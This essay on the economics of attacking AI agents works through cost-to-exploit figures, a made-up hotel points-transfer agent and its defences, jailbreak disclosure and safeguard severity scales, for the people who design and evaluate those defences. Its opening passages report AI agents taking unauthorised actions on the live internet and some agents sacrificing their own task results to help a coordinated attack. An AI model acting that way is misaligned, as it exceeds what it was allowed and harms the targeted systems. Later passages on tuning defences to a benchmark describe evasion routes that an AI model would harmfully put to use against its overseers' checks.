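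The second was the risk to an agent's own result. METR reports that some agents took part in experiments that might have made them fail their own task, in order to produce information for the group. In a made-up example, an experiment lowers one agent's chance of passing from 40 to 30 percent and raises the chances of 99 others by one percentage point each, so the group can expect 0.89 more passes overall. An agent that maximises its own score would not run this experiment, but a group acting as a single attacker would have one of its agents run it. The behaviour METR describes looks more like that of a single attacker, though training could produce it without any agent making the calculation.

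A cost-to-exploit figure for this intrusion would still indicate what a person with similar agents might have to pay to repeat it, and that person could weigh the cost against the gain. The figure would not have helped predict the intrusion itself, because nobody compared the cost with the benefit.

Deterrence would have to work through OpenAI. As the operator, OpenAI can cap each agent's spending, and the cap applies whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Penalties would also have to fall on the company, since an agent has no money of its own. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to spend more on containment. Hugging Face controls neither the cap nor the containment, so its own defences have to hold against an attacker it can't deter.

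CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, reported in 2026 that two other models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 19 instances.

### Misjudged odds and borrowed attacks

Attackers who do weigh cost against gain have to rely on estimates, which are often poor. Economists use the term bounded rationality for decisions people make with limited information, time and skill. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* cites earlier criticism of game-theoretic security models for assuming that attackers know everything relevant and decide rationally.

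An attacker who can't judge the chance of success can copy whatever worked for someone else. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom develop their own attacks and instead take them from a shared pool, often by buying them. Old exploits may therefore stay in use because a few sellers choose carefully and everyone else copies. AI agents can also build on earlier work. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made. A system that somebody has already partly broken may thus cost less to exploit than a test on a fresh copy indicates.

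Attackers also misjudge the chance of getting caught. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* describes a novice who used AI agents to break into 14 organisations but left logs revealing their identity and location in Addis Ababa. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that the hackers NorForge watched also left their control panels open to anyone who found them, including the controls for starting and stopping attacks. These attackers underestimated *q* in the payoff formula. Even a penalty large enough to give an attack a negative expected payoff can't deter someone who thinks it will never apply.

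Others misjudge what they can achieve. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found that an attacker's skill largely determines how much they get out of AI. Unskilled attackers can build malicious projects that technically work, but they lack the expertise to take them further, so they may gain little even if they spent little.

Some errors make attackers more cautious than the model predicts. Most people are loss averse, which means losing $60 bothers them more than gaining $60 pleases them. Suppose an attack has an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $60, for an average gain of $20. An attacker who weights losses twice as heavily as gains values it at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 2 × 60 = −$10, and declines. People also tend to avoid bets whose odds they don't know, so a defender might deter some attackers by keeping them unsure of their chances. The US intelligence research agency IARPA has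 funded work on both tendencies in attackers, including *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025) and *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025).

A defender can't assume that overestimates and underestimates of an attack's value cancel out, because the people who overestimate it are the ones who attack. Suppose an attack costs $25 and is worth $20, and 100 potential attackers estimate its value at amounts spread evenly between $10 and $30. The average estimate is correct, and a model with a single well-informed attacker predicts no attacks. But 25 of the 100 think the attack is worth more than $25, so they attack and lose $5 each on average. Some will learn from the loss and stop, but newcomers with equally poor estimates will take their place.

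## Using a cost figure to decide how much defence is enough

Suppose a hotel chain is about to let its AI customer-service agent transfer up to $500 worth of points out of a guest's loyalty account. An attacker who tricks the agent into transferring a stranger's points can sell them. The hotel chain has to choose its defences before launch. All figures for the hotel chain are made up.

### From a measured cost to a target

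The hotel can't use a published figure such as ACE's $10.21, because that figure was measured on a different agent with different tools. The hotel hires a tester, whose adaptive attacker makes 1,000 attempts at $0.40 each and succeeds 20 times. The success probability is therefore 2 percent, and the cost to exploit is $20 per account. Failed attempts carry no penalty yet, so the break-even value is also $20.

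Thieves get about 40 cents on the dollar for stolen points, so one account can bring in at most $200. At these figures a thief can make up to $180 per account, so the agent isn't ready to launch.

A break-even value just above $200 would be enough if both numbers were exact. But with only 20 successes, the true cost could be as low as $13, and someone may know a method that costs a third as much as the tester's. Covering both possibilities requires a safety factor of about 5. The allowance for a better method is a guess and may be too small. Expert guidance raised the hit rate to 12 times that of random search against Grok and 26 times against Gemini, so a hotel that had tested with a crude attacker would need a much larger factor.

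If an account is worth $200 to a thief, a factor of 5 means the break-even value has to reach $1,000. If the hotel can make an account worth less to the thief, that target falls too.

### Which term each defence changes

| Measure | What changes | Yearly cost | Break-even value | Gain | Break-even ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $0 | $20 | $200 | 0.1 |
| Rate limit | *c* rises from $0.40 to $1.40 | $1,000 | $70 | $200 | 0.35 |
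| Monitoring with account bans | *q* rises from 0 to 20%, *F* from 0 to $10 | $6,000 | $120 | $200 | 0.6 |
| Reduced permissions | *V* falls from $200 to $10 | $9,000 | $20 | $10 | 2 |
| Filter | *p* falls from 2% to 0.5% | $12,000 | $80 | $200 | 0.4 |

The rate limit allows ten conversations a month per account. Opening an account requires a phone number, which costs an attacker $10, so each attempt costs an extra dollar. A patient attacker can avoid some of this cost by waiting until the next month and reusing the same numbers.

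Monitoring and bans only work together. Monitoring determines *q*, the chance that the hotel notices an attempt, and the ban determines *F*, what the attacker loses if caught. If the hotel also asked for an identity document that cost a thief $40 to fake or buy, the expected penalty would rise from $2 to $10 per attempt and the break-even value to $520, but honest guests would have to show the document too.

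Reducing the agent's permissions improves the ratio more than the other measures do. Staff must then approve anything beyond $25 per account, an amount worth $10 to a thief. The agent is as easy to fool as before, so a test of its cost to exploit would show no improvement.

No single measure reaches 5, so the hotel has to combine them.

| Package | Yearly cost | Break-even value | Gain | Break-even ÷ gain |
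|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, rate limit | $10,000 | $70 | $10 | 7 |
| Permissions, monitoring with bans | $15,000 | $120 | $10 | 12 |
| Permissions, rate limit, filter | $22,000 | $280 | $10 | 28 |
| Permissions, monitoring with bans, filter | $27,000 | $480 | $10 | 48 |
| Everything except permissions | $19,000 | $528 | $200 | 2.6 |

The cheapest package that reaches 5 costs $10,000 a year, and it is worth buying if the hotel would otherwise lose more than that to theft. (In the last row, the rate limit and the bans overlap. An account lasts 4.5 attempts on average, so replacing accounts adds $2.24 per attempt instead of $3.)

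Other attackers would call for a different package. In a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks, RAND (2026) expects that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state is more likely to respond to a higher cost (*c*) or a higher chance of getting caught (*q*).

### How long the figure has to last

The hotel's ratio of 7 describes the day of the test. If the cost of an attack halves every *h* months, a figure that has to stay above a threshold for *t* months must start at

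threshold × 2^(*t*/*h*).

With a halving time of four months, holding a $1,000 threshold for a year takes 2³ × $1,000, or $8,000 today.

| Halving time | Needed today to hold $1,000 for 4 months | For 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $4,000 | $64,000 |
| 4 months | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| 8 months | $1,414 | $2,828 |
| 12 months | $1,260 | $2,000 |

The assumed halving time makes a large difference over a year, but the evidence for it is rough. An attack's token cost is the number of tokens times their price, and both have been falling. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the price halves every 3.8 months at the slowest and every 1.2 months at the fastest. Xiao and colleagues measured a 70.2 percent fall in tokens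 per exploit on smart contracts, which gives a halving time of 3.4 months if the fall took six months and 6.9 months if it took a year. An attacker may not get the full benefit of both falls, because the fall in price comes from switching to a cheaper model of the same ability and the fall in tokens from switching to a more capable one. Four months is close to the slow end for prices and within the range for tokens, so it is a reasonable planning assumption, though it isn't a cautious one or a measured rate for attacks on customer-service agents.

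Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a much steeper fall. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, tested seven generally available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was out of reach in May 2026, cost $43 to find in July, and cost $4.24 in September, so the cost halved about every 18 days between July and September. At that rate, attacks would become about a million times cheaper over a year, and the hotel would need a figure of over $1 billion today to still meet its $1,000 threshold a year from now. But the fall more likely reflects newer models becoming good enough to find this particular flaw, which can happen only once per flaw, than a lasting trend. The result also covers only one flaw in ordinary software, and Xint, which chose to publicise it, profits from worry about such flaws.

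The hotel also has to ask why the cost is falling. If only tokens get cheaper, an eightfold fall cuts the token cost of an attempt on the $10,000 package from $0.40 to $0.05, but the attacker still pays $1 for phone numbers. The ratio drops from 7 to 5.25 and the package still passes. If attackers instead become eight times as successful, *p* rises from 2 to 16 percent, the ratio drops to 0.9, and theft becomes profitable again. Defences that make an attacker pay for something other than computing therefore protect well against cheaper tokens but not against better attacks.

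To be safe against an eightfold fall in the whole figure, the hotel needs a ratio of 40 today, which means buying the $27,000 package. If it tested every four months, it could start with a ratio of 10, at $15,000 a year. If the figure then falls as assumed, the hotel has to move up to the $22,000 package after four months and the $27,000 package after eight, spending about $21,300 over the year, plus the price of two more tests. If the figure doesn't fall, the hotel stays at $15,000, so frequent testing saves the most money when the margin turns out to be larger than necessary.

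### After somebody publishes the attack

A margin of this kind covers a gradual fall in cost, but publishing an attack can remove most of the cost in a day. Suppose a hobbyist finds a message that makes the hotel's agent transfer points 60 percent of the time, and posts it online. Finding it may have cost thousands of dollars, but anyone who copies it pays only the per-target cost. Against the $10,000 package, the break-even value falls from $70 to $2.33, which is below the $10 an account still yields. If the message also gets past the filter, the break-even value for the $27,000 package is $4.

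If there is a 10 percent chance each month that someone publishes a working attack, the chance of it happening within a year is 72 percent. That person may be a hobbyist who searches for fun, so a high discovery cost may not deter them. The price later attackers pay therefore depends on the finder who charges least, who may give the attack away.

Limiting the number of victims helps more here than a larger margin. If the agent stops all transfers once the day's total reaches $1,000, copiers can together rob 40 accounts a day, for a total profit of about $307. Someone who had spent $2,000 developing the attack would have to use up the whole limit every day for almost a week to recover the money. However, once the limit is reached, honest guests can't transfer points for the rest of the day.

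How long a copied attack keeps working also depends on how soon the vendor learns of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report one. For jailbreaks that help with weapons, both companies required a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covered even resolved findings. Many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

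Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer a limited embargo, where the finder keeps the attack private while vendors fix it, as is customary for ordinary software. During the embargo, anyone else who wants to use the attack still has to pay to discover it. Without an embargo, vendors and copiers learn about the attack at the same time.

Patching a jailbreak doesn't restore the full cost of discovering one either. When Timm and colleagues built their test from public jailbreaks, they adapted the techniques instead of copying the prompts, because vendors patch exact prompts that circulate widely. The technique behind a patched prompt can still work in new wording. An attacker who starts from that prompt pays only for the rewording, so a test that starts from scratch overstates that attacker's cost.

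### Attackers who can go elsewhere

A thief who can no longer make money from the hotel's guests can turn to a rival hotel. Economists and criminologists call this displacement. It protects the first hotel, though total theft may stay the same. But it works only if the thief has to choose between the two. The hacker whom NorForge watched attacked more than 1,200 websites at about $4 each, and someone with tools that cheap can attack both hotels. Being a worse target than its rival then doesn't protect the first hotel, which has to make attacks on it unprofitable.

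FAR.AI applies the idea of displacement to jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so the security of the whole ecosystem greatly depends on the weakest frontier models within reach. For an attacker who can use any of *n* models equally well, the cost is

min(*C*₁, *C*₂, …, *Cₙ*).

If one model costs $58 to jailbreak, raising the cost of jailbreaking another from $14,200 to $100,000 doesn't raise the cost for an attacker who can use either. This is the reasoning behind a shared minimum for safeguards, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards.

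The weakest model an attacker can reach may not be on the leaderboard. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, to write many of the harmful requests for their test. There is also some evidence that dangerous groups use several models. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research finding that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices. This confirms that one group could reach five companies' models, but not that it switched between them because of refusals.

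FAR.AI's argument is weaker when the models are not equally useful to an attacker. Suppose a $14,200 jailbreak of the best model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, while a $58 jailbreak of a weaker model raises it by one. The extra point is worth the extra $14,142 to anyone who values success at more than about $1.4 million. So the best model's safeguards still matter against the attackers with the most ambitious goals, even though a cheaper jailbreak exists.

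Trying several models can also expose an attacker. According to *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of RAND's conclusions, someone who probes different models and contacts several suppliers leaves signs that look ambiguous to each company alone but form a recognisable pattern together. Shopping around would therefore raise *q* if the companies pooled these signs, which no company can arrange by itself.

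The argument doesn't apply to attackers who need one particular target. A man who wants to know where his former partner is staying gains nothing from a rival hotel's agent, so raising the cost of getting the booking from the partner's hotel can stop him even if every other hotel's agent is easy to exploit. But he can still choose the cheapest way to get the information from that hotel. If the receptionist gives out room numbers over the phone, a more secure agent won't protect the guest.

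A stalker isn't after points, so the $25 limit and the daily stop don't affect him. The hotel should keep the agent from reading out bookings, even if the figures for theft look excellent. A deployment needs a separate calculation for each kind of breach, because a defence that makes theft pointless can leave stalking as easy as before.

### Attacker effort in two proposed standards

The hotel set its own target, but developers and governments would need to agree on one for dangerous capabilities. Two proposals from 2026 factor in attacker effort but don't give a dollar amount.

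Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates a jailbreak that someone has already found, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating adds up scores on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
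- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

Capability gain and breadth correspond roughly to *V*, discoverability to the one-time cost, and ease of weaponization to the cost of using the technique. Adding the scores makes sense if each point represents a constant factor. A gain score is then the logarithm of a gain, an ease score is minus the logarithm of a cost, and their sum is the logarithm of gain divided by cost. Gain divided by cost is the inverse of the hotel's ratio. However, Anthropic describes only the final levels as exponential, and the individual points may not be.

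A jailbreak's discoverability score jumps when somebody posts it, but the score is 0 if a trusted reporter is keeping the jailbreak confidential. A simple trick that others could find in an afternoon can therefore get the same discoverability score as one that takes months to find.

Capability gain allows for displacement because it counts only help that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the gain is zero, which makes the whole rating zero. By the same logic, a jailbreak becomes less severe if a competitor releases a badly protected model that gives the same help. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but if every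 vendor reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak models as a reason not to repair its own.

The other proposal, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, is a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that rates deployments instead of jailbreaks. Developers would report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, how capable the model remains once they have, and how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. They would report separately on each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Requirements would become stricter as the model gave more help with biology.

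GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would show whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. A deployment might then be rated adequate against a lone amateur but not against a state laboratory, whereas Anthropic's scale gives each jailbreak a single rating regardless of the attacker. The sketch is preliminary, and the report has not been formally peer reviewed. GovAI points out that most current evaluations test the safeguards around the model but leave out access controls and monitoring after release, a gap that also affects cost figures. At the hotel, monitoring with bans raised the break-even value from $20 to $120, which a test of only the model and its filter would have missed.

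### Raising the figure without raising security

Once customers or regulators act on a cost figure, vendors have a reason to raise it as cheaply as they can. The simplest way is to tune the defence to the benchmark's attacker. If the hotel trains its filter on the tester's transcripts, the tester's success rate might fall from 2 percent to 0.05 percent, which would raise the reported cost from $20 to $800, but a thief using a different method might still pay $20.

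Honest developers also train on known attacks to improve their defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. To find out whether the filter learned something general, the hotel can test it with a second attacker that the filter's developers have never seen. The filter has improved in general if that attacker's cost also rises from $20 to several hundred dollars, but has only learned to recognise the first tester's attacks if the cost stays near $20.

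Testers can make it harder for developers to tune models to a test by keeping their material private. SecureBio, which evaluates models for biological risk, gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't optimise for specific tasks. It also forbids them to train on its evaluations. Keeping material private conflicts with the case for publishing the outcome of every request, but a tester could publish results by category and keep the prompts secret.

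A vendor can also choose favourable settings. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) warns that changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change its score on an evaluation, and that reports don't always state the setting. A vendor could submit its model for evaluation at the highest setting but sell most customers access at a cheaper one.

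Prices can also distort the ranking. FAR.AI's formula multiplies the number of attempts by the price of each, so a vendor that doubled its prices would double its cost to exploit without blocking any more attacks. Longer answers would also raise the figure by making each attempt more expensive. Publishing the number of attempts next to the dollar figure lets readers see both effects.

Severity ratings are also open to pressure, because developers usually grade the jailbreaks that outsiders report to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate a successful attack. Under Anthropic's draft, a grader may raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated one but never lower it. A developer could still give the jailbreak low scores on the four axes, so an outside grader would need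 to be able to check those scores too.
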